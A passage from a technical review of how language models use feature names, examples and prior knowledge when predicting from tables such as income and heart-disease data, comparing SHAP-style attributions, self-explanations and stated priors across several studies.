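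Ma and colleagues scored each prediction from +1 (it followed the original roles) to −1 (it followed the swapped roles). The median score was between 0.61 and 0.98 with the right names, depending on the type of formula, 0 with neutral descriptions, and negative with swapped names. The score was higher with the right names than with swapped names in 92% of 2,500 paired tests, and it changed sign as expected in 69%. This is strong evidence that names can determine the direction of an effect, at least for textbook formulas.

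### Permuted values and changed units

Permuting the values had the largest effect on T0. Its AUCs fell to 0.26 and 0.23, which means it ranked people in close to the reverse of the right order. This can happen when the permutation swaps good values with bad ones. If "married" and "never married" are exchanged, a model that uses the meaning of the words will give married people low scores. An AUC far below 0.5 is therefore better evidence that T0 used the values than an AUC of 0.5 would be. T0's heart-disease predictions evidently depended on the values too, even though its AUC with the correct ones was only 0.52.

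The exact scores depend on which values were swapped. The scores barely varied across five repeats, so the repeats probably all used the same permutation, and another one could have given a much higher AUC. The effect is easier to predict if we reverse the values, exchanging the highest with the lowest and so on. The sign of each attribution should then reverse when we label it with the person's true value.

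Some scoring methods hide this reversal. *Do You Even Need More Data?* replaces any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus the AUC, which would turn T0's 0.26 into 0.74. That makes sense for measuring how much information the predictions contain, but this test is meant to detect whether they are reversed.

Changing the units tests whether a model interprets numbers correctly. A blood pressure of 120 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg) is the same as 16.0 kilopascals (kPa), so the prediction should be the same whichever the prompt gives, as long as it states the unit. Ma and colleagues' rescaling was a more severe change, because the values were no longer realistic for the features they were named as. It removed about a third of the benefit of correct names, which suggests that the models' predictions also depend on whether the values are realistic for the named features.

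Hegselmann and colleagues also adjusted for inflation. They multiplied capital gains and losses by 1.79, the rise in prices from 1994 to 2021, or raised the $50,000 threshold in the question by the same factor, or did both. T0's AUC stayed at 0.80 every time. Most people in the table have no capital gains or losses, so changing those could have little effect. Raising the threshold to about $89,500 should lower everyone's predicted probability, which might not change the AUC. But accuracy, which depends on the level of the predictions, didn't change either. T0's predictions may have depended little on the amount in the question.

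### Reversing the outcome

Researchers can reverse the outcome by asking for the probability that someone earns $50,000 or less. The two answers should add up to 1, so the typical income row's 0.354 should become 0.646, and its log-odds should change from −0.60 to +0.60. Every attribution should keep its size and change its sign. If a model tends to answer "Yes" or give high numbers, its two answers will add up to more than 1.

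Rewording the question is a weaker test than reversing it. Hegselmann and colleagues tried five wordings, including "Does this person earn a lot of money?", and T0's AUC on income averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its ranking didn't depend on the exact wording, but a model that gave higher answers for any pleasant-sounding value would also have passed this test.

### Examples that agree with the known pattern

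Labelled rows soon made up for missing or wrong names. After 64 rows, T0's AUC on income was 0.84 or 0.85 for every version except permuted values, where it was 0.79. On heart disease, all four versions were within 0.05 of each other after 16 rows. The small remaining gap for permuted values on income may be partly due to the method, which lost detail by sorting numbers into ten bins before exchanging them.

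Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. *Do You Even Need More Data?* introduces TabLens, a benchmark that separately varies four sources of information: what the model already knows, the column names and task description, expert rules, and labelled examples. On 24 public datasets, adding both the names and the description raised the zero-shot AUC of the four larger models by 0.08 to 0.14, but with 64 examples in the prompt, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.03. GPT-4o-mini did better with neither the names nor the description than with just one of them, so a test with neutral names should state whether the task description stayed in the prompt.

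Adding more examples soon stopped helping GPT-4o-mini much. The first four raised its AUC by 0.038, while going from 8 to 64 added only 0.018. The AUC of TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables, rose from 0.696 with four examples to 0.845 with 64.

To test outside knowledge, the researchers had a language model invent 24 datasets and write decision rules for them. Given only these rules, the five models had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. Adding a description of the task raised the AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.86. This description is text in the prompt, not the model's learned prior, although the results table calls it a "prior". The rules agreed with what a language model had already learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written rule can override a learned prior.

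The labelled examples have the same problem. They agreed with the column names, so the benefit of names could have shrunk because the examples outweighed the prior, or only because they supplied the same information. Distinguishing these explanations requires examples that contradict the names.

### Examples that contradict it

Ma and colleagues did this for 12 of their formulas by replacing some or all of the five examples with ones that followed the swapped roles. When all five were replaced, the median score fell from 0.89 to −0.24 with the right names and from 0 to −0.86 with neutral descriptions. For four of the five models, each swapped example seemed to have about the same effect with or without names, so the names changed only the starting point, as a prior does in Bayesian statistics.

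Models differed widely in how much the names affected their predictions compared with the examples. Ma and colleagues measured this with a prior weight, which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have none. It was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It also varied by formula, from 0.17 to 1.00. For the soil-strength formula, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them. In a larger test with 20 examples, the weight fell towards zero as more examples contradicted the names.

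An example that follows an exact formula is strong evidence of the formula, but one person's income is weak evidence of how income varies with education. In the invented income predictor, a salesperson has a 0.45 chance of a high income with a bachelor's degree and 0.35 with some college. Suppose an ideal Bayesian reasoner starts out thinking this pattern is 20 times as likely as the reverse, with the two probabilities swapped, but the examples come from a population where the reverse is true. It would need to see roughly 140 people before it found the two patterns equally likely. A model that keeps its prior after 20 such people may be weighing the evidence sensibly. If every graduate in the examples had a low income and everyone else had a high one, about 14 people would be enough.

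### Learning from unnamed columns

A model may also stick to its prior because it can't find the new pattern in the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 learns from examples by replacing the column and class names with numbers, putting all the training rows in the prompt, and allowing no tools. On their 11 benchmark datasets, Claude scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the score for always choosing the most common class and 1 is the best conventional method's score.

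The researchers then replaced the columns with random mixtures of the originals and varied the number of mixtures. More mixtures preserve more of the information. As the number grew, eight conventional methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, it was usually no better than always choosing the most common class. The same happened on 20 artificial datasets that spread only two columns' worth of information over as many as 64 columns.

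Garnelo and Czarnecki rejected four other explanations:

- Claude could read the format, since it found and copied the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it.
- Rounding the numbers made no difference.
- Asking for fewer predictions at a time didn't help.
- Separating the classes completely helped Claude only a little, while the conventional methods did well.

When the data had two columns, Claude's predictions matched those of a standard method based on distances between points 91.6% of the time, so it seems to have given new points the labels of nearby ones. On the benchmark datasets, none of 252 conventional models matched more than 64.8% of its predictions. The researchers don't claim to know what inside the model causes this.

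The benchmark results leave out the heart-disease data because no conventional method predicted its original five grades better than guessing. But the heart-disease table has 11 features and the income table has 14, which is enough for the problem to matter. If contradicting examples fail to change a prediction, researchers should repeat the test with neutral names. If the model learns the reversed pattern with neutral names but not with the real ones, the prior is probably responsible. If it doesn't learn the pattern with either, the test shows nothing about the prior.

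Ma and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Even without names, their models reached a median R² of roughly 0.82 with 100 examples, on datasets with 4 to 30 features. Their models predicted numbers instead of classes and made one prediction per prompt, while Garnelo and Czarnecki's smallest batches had about seven. It isn't clear whether these differences explain the gap.

### A test for blood pressure

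Suppose a model's heart-disease prediction rises when a patient's blood pressure changes from "normal" to "high". It may have learned that high blood pressure raises the risk, or the word "high" may raise its answer whatever it describes. These changes to the prompt can help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change | Medical knowledge | The word "high" raises the answer | A bigger number raises the answer |
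|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure from "normal" to "high" | Up | Up | No change |
| Blood pressure from 120 to 160 mm Hg | Up | No change | Up |
| Blood pressure from 16.0 to 21.3 kPa | Up by the same amount | No change | Up, but probably by less |
| Maximum heart rate in exercise from "average" to "high" | Down | Up | No change |
| Waiting-room ticket number from "average" to "high" | No change | Up | No change |
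| Blood pressure from "normal" to "high", asking how likely it is that the arteries are healthy | Down | Up | No change |

The heart-rate change is especially useful because it also tests whether the model treats any high value in a patient as a bad sign. If it does, the predicted risk should rise, whereas medical knowledge implies that it should fall.

The researchers could make each change for 100 randomly chosen patients, keep their other features fixed, and average the differences in log-odds. Suppose "high" blood pressure raises the log-odds of heart disease by 0.50 and lowers the log-odds of healthy arteries by 0.30. If the word itself adds the same amount to both answers, and its medical meaning raises one as much as it lowers the other, then the meaning accounts for (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.40 and the word for (0.50 − 0.30)/2 = 0.10. If the two averages are independent and each has a standard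 error of 0.05, both parts have a standard error of about 0.035. The word probably has some effect, but most of the 0.50 comes from the meaning.

The phrase "high blood pressure" also often appears near "heart disease" in text, so a model could pass the tests that use words by associating the two phrases. The tests with numbers are harder to pass this way, because the model has to treat both 160 mm Hg and 21.3 kPa as high.

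### What a null result means

If swapping two names leaves an attribution unchanged, the model may be ignoring the names. But it may also be using the values to identify the features, for example by processing "bachelor's degree" as education even under the heading "Occupation". Swapping the names of columns that contain similar-looking numbers, such as age and weekly hours, makes this less likely. The feature may also have had no effect under its right name, so there was nothing to change.

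Rounding in the probabilities a model writes can also hide a small change in its prediction. A study should therefore include an edit that ought to have a large effect, such as adding exercise-induced angina. If the prediction doesn't change then either, the null result for names is only weak evidence that names have no effect.

It also helps to report how large an effect the test could have missed. Suppose an attribution is 0.60 and swapping the names changes it by 0.02. If the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.09, the name contributes little. If it runs from −0.60 to 0.64, the name could account for the whole attribution.

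## Comparing the attributions with the model's own account

Researchers can also ask a language model which features matter and in which direction. Its answer, called a self-explanation, takes about one prompt per feature, while SHAP attributions can take hundreds of model calls per person. The answer may be right about the world but wrong about the model's own predictions, or the reverse, so researchers have to check it against both.

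### Ways to ask

| Question | Possible answer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the feature push? | "Positive" | Compare it with the sign of the attributions |
| How strongly, from −10 to 10? | Education: 8 | Train a small model to weight its features in these proportions, and see if it predicts better |
| What distribution should the feature's regression coefficient have? | Normal, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 | Compare it with the coefficient in real data, or use it as a prior in a Bayesian regression |
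| What change would reverse the prediction? | A blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 | Make the change and ask for a new prediction |
| Why did you make this prediction? | A short paragraph | See if it helps a reader guess the model's other predictions |

The checks on strengths and distributions show whether an answer is true of the world, while the other three show whether it describes the model's behaviour.

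### Stated directions on three financial tasks

AlMarri and colleagues also compared the self-explanations of their four small models with the attributions. The models predicted whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan in full, and whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would expire within a month. As before, they took each numerical feature's direction from the correlation between its values and its SHAP values over 250 rows. Correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 counted as neutral.

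They got the self-explanations by sending a separate prompt for each feature. Each prompt contained the task, the positive class, such as bankruptcy, and the question "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" The model had to answer "positive", "neutral" or "negative". In a second version, it also had to give a brief rationale. The table shows the number of features for which the answer matched the attributions, first without the rationale and then with it.

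| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10, 13 | 8, 8 | 5, 6 | 50%, 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7, 6 | 5, 7 | 9, 8 | 46%, 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 7, 4 | 3, 7 | 4, 5 | 29%, 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3, 6 | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 25%, 29% |

Random guessing would match 33% on average, so two of the models scored barely above chance or below it. The models often stated the wrong direction even for their three most important features. For example, Qwen and Mistral each called their most important bankruptcy feature positive, although its attributions were strongly negative. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that zero-shot language models can't identify a feature's impact on classification.

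They also describe the benefit of asking for a rationale as moderate but consistent. Across all four models, asking for one raised the number of matches from 69 to 78 out of 188. But the number fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and task, and Llama's total didn't change.

In the earlier comparison with LightGBM, the attributions had the same sign for 55% to 60% of features on average. That comparison had two possible answers instead of three, so its higher percentages don't show that the models behaved more like LightGBM than like their own descriptions.

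### Why the answers didn't match

AlMarri and colleagues think the self-explanations came from "lexical priors", meaning word associations with feature names such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities". This may be right, but the prediction prompts contained the same names, so the names can explain the mismatch only if they influenced the stated directions more than the predictions. Hiding the names in both prompts would test this. AlMarri and colleagues recommend neutral names but report no results with them.

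The question was vague. A model might call profit "positive" because profit is good for a company, but the scoring would take this to mean that profit makes bankruptcy more likely. The loan task avoids this problem because its positive class, full repayment, is also the good outcome. Across both versions of the prompt, the answers matched for 47% of features on loans, 35% on bankruptcy and 38% on licences. We would expect this if the wording caused some of the mismatches, though the tasks differ in other ways too. An easy test would be to ask how likely the company is to survive.

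The question also didn't mention the model's own predictions. A model could therefore answer it properly from general knowledge of finance, even if it used the feature differently when making predictions. AlMarri and colleagues didn't compare the answers with the finance literature, so some of the stated directions may be right and the attributions wrong.

Weak predictions could be another cause. AlMarri and colleagues describe performance as consistently above chance, but on licences Llama had an AUC of 0.44 and Qwen 0.43, both below chance. A poor predictor can in principle still describe itself accurately, but if its predictions barely depend on a feature, it has no clear direction to report. Several licence features, such as whether the employee is British, also have no obvious direction in the real world.

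The attributions are noisy. With 250 rows, a feature with no real correlation will have a measured correlation outside ±0.1 about 11% of the time. The bankruptcy features are financial ratios with some extreme values. One of them, operating profit divided by financial expenses, runs from −12 to 4,117 even after excluding the top and bottom 1% of companies. A handful of companies can determine the correlation for a feature like this, so a rank correlation would be safer.

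The study gives good reason not to rely on short self-explanations from small models. It can't show how much of the mismatch came from the models and how much from the question or the attributions.

### A clearer question about loans

In a separate study of loan defaults, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether a feature would affect the loan application positively, negatively or not at all. This wording leaves less room for confusion. The loans came from the same public file as in the three-task study.

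For two features, the paper compares the direction of effect the models stated with their attributions. All three models answered that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The attributions matched this, except that Gemma's turned positive at high ratios. Statements and attributions also matched for the lender's risk rating, which runs from A1 (safest) to G5. According to the abstract, self-explanations often fail to match the attributions, but these results are mostly matches. Two familiar features are too few to show how often the two match.

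The language models' attributions also differed from LightGBM's. LightGBM relied most on the detailed risk rating, while all three language models relied most on the coarser letter grade and almost ignored the length of the loan. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered the language models' predictions. AlMarri and colleagues think this difference may indicate unreliable reasoning. However, lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a high rate should go with less repayment, and the language models' predictions fit this raw association. LightGBM's may reflect an adjusted association among borrowers who have the same risk rating but different rates.

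### Stated priors for heart disease

Asking a model for a distribution gives a fuller account of its prior, because the answer includes a direction, a size and a degree of confidence. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues did this for the Cleveland heart data in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025). They described a logistic regression on age, sex, resting blood pressure, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and ST depression, and asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small ChatGPT model for a normal distribution for each coefficient. They requested two sets of priors from each model, one moderately informative and one wider and weakly informative, with a justification and a stated level of confidence for each set.

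In the moderately informative sets, all three models gave all six features the same sign as the data, including the negative sign for maximum heart rate. PRISM's attributions, from a study of two models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had the expected signs for these features. So for heart disease, the directions recent models state for the features seem to match how those features affect their predictions.

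The sizes and widths were less accurate. Riegler and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prior and the estimate from the data have the same distribution. For two normal distributions, it is

ln(σ_prior / σ_data) + [σ_data² + (μ_data − μ_prior)²] / (2σ_prior²) − 1/2

Suppose the data give a coefficient of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3. A prior with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2 has a divergence of 8.2, because it puts almost no probability near 1.5. Widening the standard deviation to 0.8 cuts the divergence to 1.1. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 has a divergence of 2.4, so a prior with no direction can have a lower divergence than an overconfident prior with the right direction.

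| Model | Average divergence, moderately informative | Average divergence, weakly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 |

All three models expressed more confidence in their moderately informative sets of priors, but Claude's and Gemini's weaker sets fit the data better. ChatGPT and Gemini centred their weaker priors on zero, which left out the directions they had already identified correctly. ChatGPT's weaker priors were also extremely wide.

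The moderately informative priors made age much more important than it was in the data, but they weren't necessarily wrong. Maximum heart rate falls with age, and the regression holds it fixed, so some of age's usual effect is attributed to heart rate. Selection for the angiogram may have weakened age's effect further. Riegler and colleagues point to the high share of people with the disease in these data. A high share alone would change only the regression's intercept, but choosing people by their symptoms and test results can also change the other coefficients.

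The prompt used the file's own column names, such as "thalach" and "oldpeak", so the models could have recognised the dataset. But a model repeating the file's coefficients wouldn't have overestimated the effect of age so badly.

Using the priors in the regression barely changed its predictions. The AUC was 0.813 without them and between 0.814 and 0.817 with them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Riegler and colleagues expected this because there was enough data to outweigh the priors. A test with 10 or 20 patients would show more clearly whether the priors contain useful information.

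### Training small models on stated strengths

Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025), in *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, ran tests with very few labelled examples. In their method, LAAT, a language model reasons about the task and then gives each feature a whole-number score from −10 to 10. Each category, such as "divorced", gets its own score. They average five sets of scores and train a small model to minimise

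prediction error + γ × (gap between the model's attributions and the scores)

Here an attribution is the change in the prediction for a small change in the feature. LAAT rescales the attributions and the scores to the same overall length, so only their signs and proportions matter. Setting γ to 100 strongly pushes a logistic regression's weights toward the stated proportions.

These are AUCs for logistic regression. The ranges cover scores from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

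| Task | One-shot, plain | One-shot, LAAT | Ten-shot, plain | Ten-shot, LAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.589 | 0.670–0.705 | 0.810 | 0.810–0.852 |
| Chronic heart failure after a heart attack | 0.505 | 0.548–0.583 | 0.593 | 0.630–0.672 |
| Diabetes | 0.539 | 0.728–0.789 | 0.738 | 0.791–0.797 |

The scores helped most when there was little data, as expected of a good prior. But Han and colleagues' rule-writing method did better in the one-shot test on income, with AUCs of 0.804 and 0.812.

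The stated strengths also helped when the training data were misleading. In one test, Vukadin and colleagues filtered a health survey so that every man in the training data had diabetes and no woman did. Plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.622 on ordinary data, while LAAT had between 0.725 and 0.790. The selection in the heart-disease files is subtler, but a stated prior could help correct for it in the same way.

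Better predictions don't show that each score is right. When Vukadin and colleagues blended GPT-4o-mini's scores with random numbers, LAAT beat the plain models until random numbers made up more than about 60% of the blend. So a few good scores for important features might be enough, even if the rest were poor. To judge an individual score, researchers still have to compare it with the literature.

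### Can a model state a pattern and then fail to use it?

A model could plausibly have learned that education raises income but fail to apply this to a row with 13 other features. Stating the pattern requires a single well-known fact, while making a prediction requires combining many facts into a number.

*AutoElicit* tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on five medical datasets. The researchers first asked the model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient, using 100 wordings of the task. They then told it to act as a linear model, had it make predictions for 25 made-up rows at a time, and fitted a regression to those predictions. They did this five times for each wording and compared the weights from the resulting 500 regressions with the stated priors. The energy statistic, which ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, was 0.18 on heart disease and between 0.15 and 0.39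 across all five datasets.

The weights behind the predictions were often centred near zero, and the researchers suspect that the model couldn't use its knowledge when predicting. The heart-disease result is weak evidence for this, because the model's stated priors for heart disease were also mostly centred on zero, so it had stated little knowledge that it could fail to use. The made-up rows were also strange, because the researchers drew each standardised value evenly from −5 to 5, which put about 60% of the values more than two standard deviations from the average.

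After 25 labelled examples of heart patients, the weights behind the model's predictions differed from those that Bayesian updating would have produced, but on a diabetes dataset the two agreed. A language model's "prior" therefore doesn't always behave like a Bayesian prior, even when the model can state it as a distribution.

Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, make the stronger claim that the language model has learned the relationships but can't turn them into predictions. Their method, LoID, derives a prior from the model's token probabilities. It gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The impact of age on income is", and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The prior's mean is the log-odds of "positive", averaged over ten sentences, and the prior is wider when the sentences disagree. A logistic regression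 with these priors, trained on a deliberately skewed part of the income data, had an AUC of 0.745, against 0.51 with priors centred on zero. When the same language model, Gemma-2-27B, predicted incomes directly, with examples from the skewed data in its prompt, its AUC was 0.603.

The income result doesn't support such a general conclusion. T0 had an AUC of 0.84 on the same dataset without being given any examples, so the low score for direct prediction may be due to the skewed examples or the prompt. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi also used the income data to choose their language model, and priors from the three models they rejected gave AUCs of 0.370 to 0.562. On a dataset of deaths among heart-failure patients, direct prediction did slightly better than LoID, scoring 0.770 against 0.753.

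LoID's numbers are also hard to interpret as effect sizes. A model that gives "positive" a 95% probability produces a mean of 2.94, whether the feature has a large effect or a tiny but well-known one. The word "positive" is also ambiguous, since many people would call the impact of smoking on heart disease negative. On a power-plant dataset, Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi found that priors with the right direction but the wrong size made predictions much worse than priors centred on zero.

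A better test would get the stated direction and the attribution from the same model and compare both with the known pattern. Researchers should ask the model about the same comparison that the attribution measures, such as whether, for two people who are otherwise alike, a bachelor's degree makes an income over $50,000 more or less likely than some college education does.

| Stated direction | Attribution | Likely explanation |
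|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the pattern and uses it |
| Right | Wrong | The model fails to use what it knows, or the attribution is noisy |
| Wrong | Right | The model misread the question, or uses a pattern that it can't describe |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model has learned the opposite pattern |

None of these studies did all of this for income or heart disease. Asking each question several times would help rule out noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both predictions and self-explanations can vary between identical runs, so a single mismatch proves little. It also warns that asking for an explanation can change the prediction, which is a reason to collect the two in separate prompts.

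### Asking what would change the prediction

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can identify the smallest change that would reverse their predictions. They built simplified datasets containing every combination of a few features. The income data had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the heart data had 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They collected each model's prediction for every combination, so they could find the smallest change that would reverse any prediction. They asked the model to propose a change, and looked up its prediction for the altered person.

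When the researchers asked for any change that would work, seven models succeeded on income an average of 97% of the time. But the proposed changes were usually much larger than necessary. On heart disease, OpenAI's o3 overshot the nearest working change by an average of half the distance between the two most different patients possible. When they asked for the smallest change, the success rate on income fell to 36%, because the changes were usually too small. On heart disease, the models found the smallest working change only 10% to 19% of the time.

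The large changes usually worked, so the models must have been good at identifying which direction would move their predictions. They were much worse at estimating how large the change needed to be. Riegler and colleagues' priors also had correct signs but unreliable sizes.

Random variation wasn't the main problem, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes on income still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. The models may not have interpreted the question as being about themselves. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found frequent references to some other model's decision boundary and no explicit attempts by the DeepSeek model to predict its own answer. But telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

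### Newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no predictions on seven datasets, including income and heart disease, and explained each one. Other language models then tried to guess what the first model would predict for a similar person, who differed in at most two features. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

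(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models would behave. Random variation in the models' answers limits the score, but for the two models the researchers checked, the limits were 78% and 91%, more than twice the actual scores.

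When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from about 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 models. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that another model could also have given, probably because the models have learned similar patterns. The remaining advantage was small but statistically clear for all five model families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour that other models lack.

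Larger models weren't always better at explaining themselves. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. About 15% of the smallest model's explanations misled all five of the models that were guessing, compared with 6% to 9% of explanations from the commercial models.

For income predictions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common than usual when they differed in sex, race or age. This counts against the idea that the models were hiding their use of sensitive features. It is also a reason for caution about education, the feature for which income attributions look most convincing. A model can correctly raise its prediction for someone with a degree and still explain poorly when the degree will change its answer.

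Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make predictions on 20 artificial two-column datasets and to state the rule behind them. The predictions and the stated rule were both right on 6 datasets and both wrong on 10. On the other 4, the predictions were right but the rule was wrong. However, Claude had to learn these patterns from examples, so the result may not carry over to income and heart disease, where a model can state a pattern it already knows from text.

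## What agreement shows about the model's internal reasoning

Suppose a model's attributions for heart disease have all the signs a cardiologist would expect. It's tempting to conclude that the model reasons as a cardiologist does, but that conclusion depends on several separate claims:

- The attributions correctly measure how the model's answers change with the features.
- The answers change the right way for patients in general, not just for the few in the study.
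- The model learned this from writing about heart disease, and isn't recalling a dataset or following a common stereotype.
- The model gets from the features to its answer by steps like a cardiologist's.

Testing more patients and repeating the measurements can show whether the model's answers generally change the right way, and choosing features carefully can help show where the model learned the pattern. But attributions come entirely from inputs and outputs, so they can't show the steps in between.

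### Two procedures with the same attributions

Two hypothetical programs predict heart disease from age, blood pressure and exercise-induced angina. One, the adder, starts at log-odds of −1.50 for a 45-year-old with normal blood pressure and no angina. It adds 0.032 for each year over 45, 0.50 for high blood pressure and 0.90 for angina.

The matcher stores a description of a stereotypical heart patient, who is 70 and has high blood pressure and angina. Anyone who fits this description gets 0.70. The matcher subtracts 0.032 for each year a person's age differs from 70, 0.50 if their blood pressure is normal, and 0.90 if they don't have angina.

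For a 70-year-old with both conditions, the adder also gives 0.70 (−1.50 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.90). Without the angina, both programs give −0.20. They agree on every patient between 45 and 70, so any attribution method that uses only answers for such patients gives them identical attributions. For example, comparing the 70-year-old with the healthy 45-year-old gives +0.80 for age, +0.50 for blood pressure and +0.90 for angina in both programs.

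We can tell the two programs apart by testing them on unusual patients. For a 90-year-old with both conditions, the adder's log-odds rise to 1.34, a probability of 0.79, while the matcher's fall to 0.06, a probability of 0.51, because 90 is far from 70. But no test of this kind could distinguish the adder from a program that looks up the adder's answers in a huge table.

Attributions can also look alike when the answers differ. A stricter matcher might add 2.20 only if all three features fit the stereotype. Each feature would then get a Shapley value of 0.73, with the same sign as the adder's. The individual comparisons averaged to get that value would show the difference, since each feature would contribute 2.20 in one-third of the orders and nothing in the rest.

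Nan and colleagues suggest a similar contrast in their football example. They think the model relies on overall impressions of the teams when asked directly, whereas PRISM focuses on the individual factors. But PRISM, not the model, adds up the contributions, so this isn't evidence that the model weighs factors one by one.

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that their language model relies on "different internal logic" from the tree model because the two only partly agreed on which features matter most. But two models that both add up weighted features would also rank those features differently if their weights differed. The language model and the tree model certainly work differently inside, but we know this from how they are built, not from the rankings.

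### Testing for reasoning from similar patients

Experiments on a model's answers can still rule out some procedures. Doctors often reason from similar past patients. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patients help a language model. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict from hospital discharge summaries which cancer patients would die within 90 days. The test set had 5,666 records from 11 types of cancer.

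With the summary alone, the average AUC was 0.858. Adding the records and outcomes of five similar patients lowered it to 0.818, and adding those of five random patients lowered it to 0.809. The pooled difference between using similar and random patients was only 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.018. Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients didn't make the predictions worse, but in 48% of cases all five had the same outcome, so shuffling left those cases unchanged.

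Choosing similar patients as examples with a better search method scored 0.021 higher than choosing patients at random, but still did worse than giving no examples. The model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples. We wouldn't expect this from a doctor learning from similar cases.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. With one wording and no examples, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, and with another it predicted death for 36%, but only 16% died. The AUC changed much less, from 0.828 to 0.858, so the model ranked patients fairly consistently even though its overall estimate of the risk varied widely. Checking that attributions have the right signs wouldn't reveal this problem.

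### The case for knowledge and the case against

A model can have reliable information about a subject without reasoning as an expert does. The evidence that language models have such information about income and heart disease is fairly strong. PRISM used no labelled examples, yet its attributions had the expected signs for seven income features and ten heart-disease features, including some whose signs sound wrong to a layperson. The predictions were accurate enough to be useful, and language models also predicted income well for people in a newer survey.

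Nan and colleagues' loan data add a third field. In their four cases, higher interest rates, longer loans, lower credit scores and a past missed payment all raised the predicted risk of default. It would be hard for a model to get the direction of so many effects right with no information about any of the three fields.

Agreement may be weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because most of these signs are easy to guess. Someone who had never studied economics, medicine or lending would also expect degrees to go with high incomes, old age with heart disease and missed payments with default. Only four cases per dataset have been published, and nobody has reported how ordinary people would do on the same features.

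The loan data also show that correct signs don't guarantee accurate predictions. PRISM's AUC on loans was only about 0.65 with either model. Compared with a reference loan of $20,000, a $10,000 loan got −0.38 but a $1,500 loan got zero. Rounding or the applicants' other features might explain this, but we wouldn't expect it from a model that had reliably learned how loan size affects risk.

Together, the results are good evidence that the models have learned many real associations, but much weaker evidence of expertise, because a well-informed layperson could produce most of the same results.

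### How far correct signs should shift belief

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a model gets the clinical sign right for ten heart-disease features. Eight are easy, such as age and blood pressure. The other two are a high maximum heart rate, which sounds bad but is a good sign, and chest pain, for which the dataset reverses the clinical pattern. These are invented chances of getting each sign right under three explanations:

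| Result | Expert knowledge | Dataset recall | Common stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy sign is right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All eight easy signs are right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| High maximum heart rate lowers the risk | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chest pain is worse than no symptoms | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If we start by giving each explanation the same probability, the evidence changes them as follows:

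| Evidence so far | Expert knowledge | Dataset recall | Common stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Eight easy signs | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Also the heart-rate sign | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Also the chest-pain sign | 75% | 8% | 16% |

The eight easy signs raise the probability of expert knowledge by only about 4 percentage points, while the other two raise it by 38. On their own, those two would have raised it from 33% to 69%.

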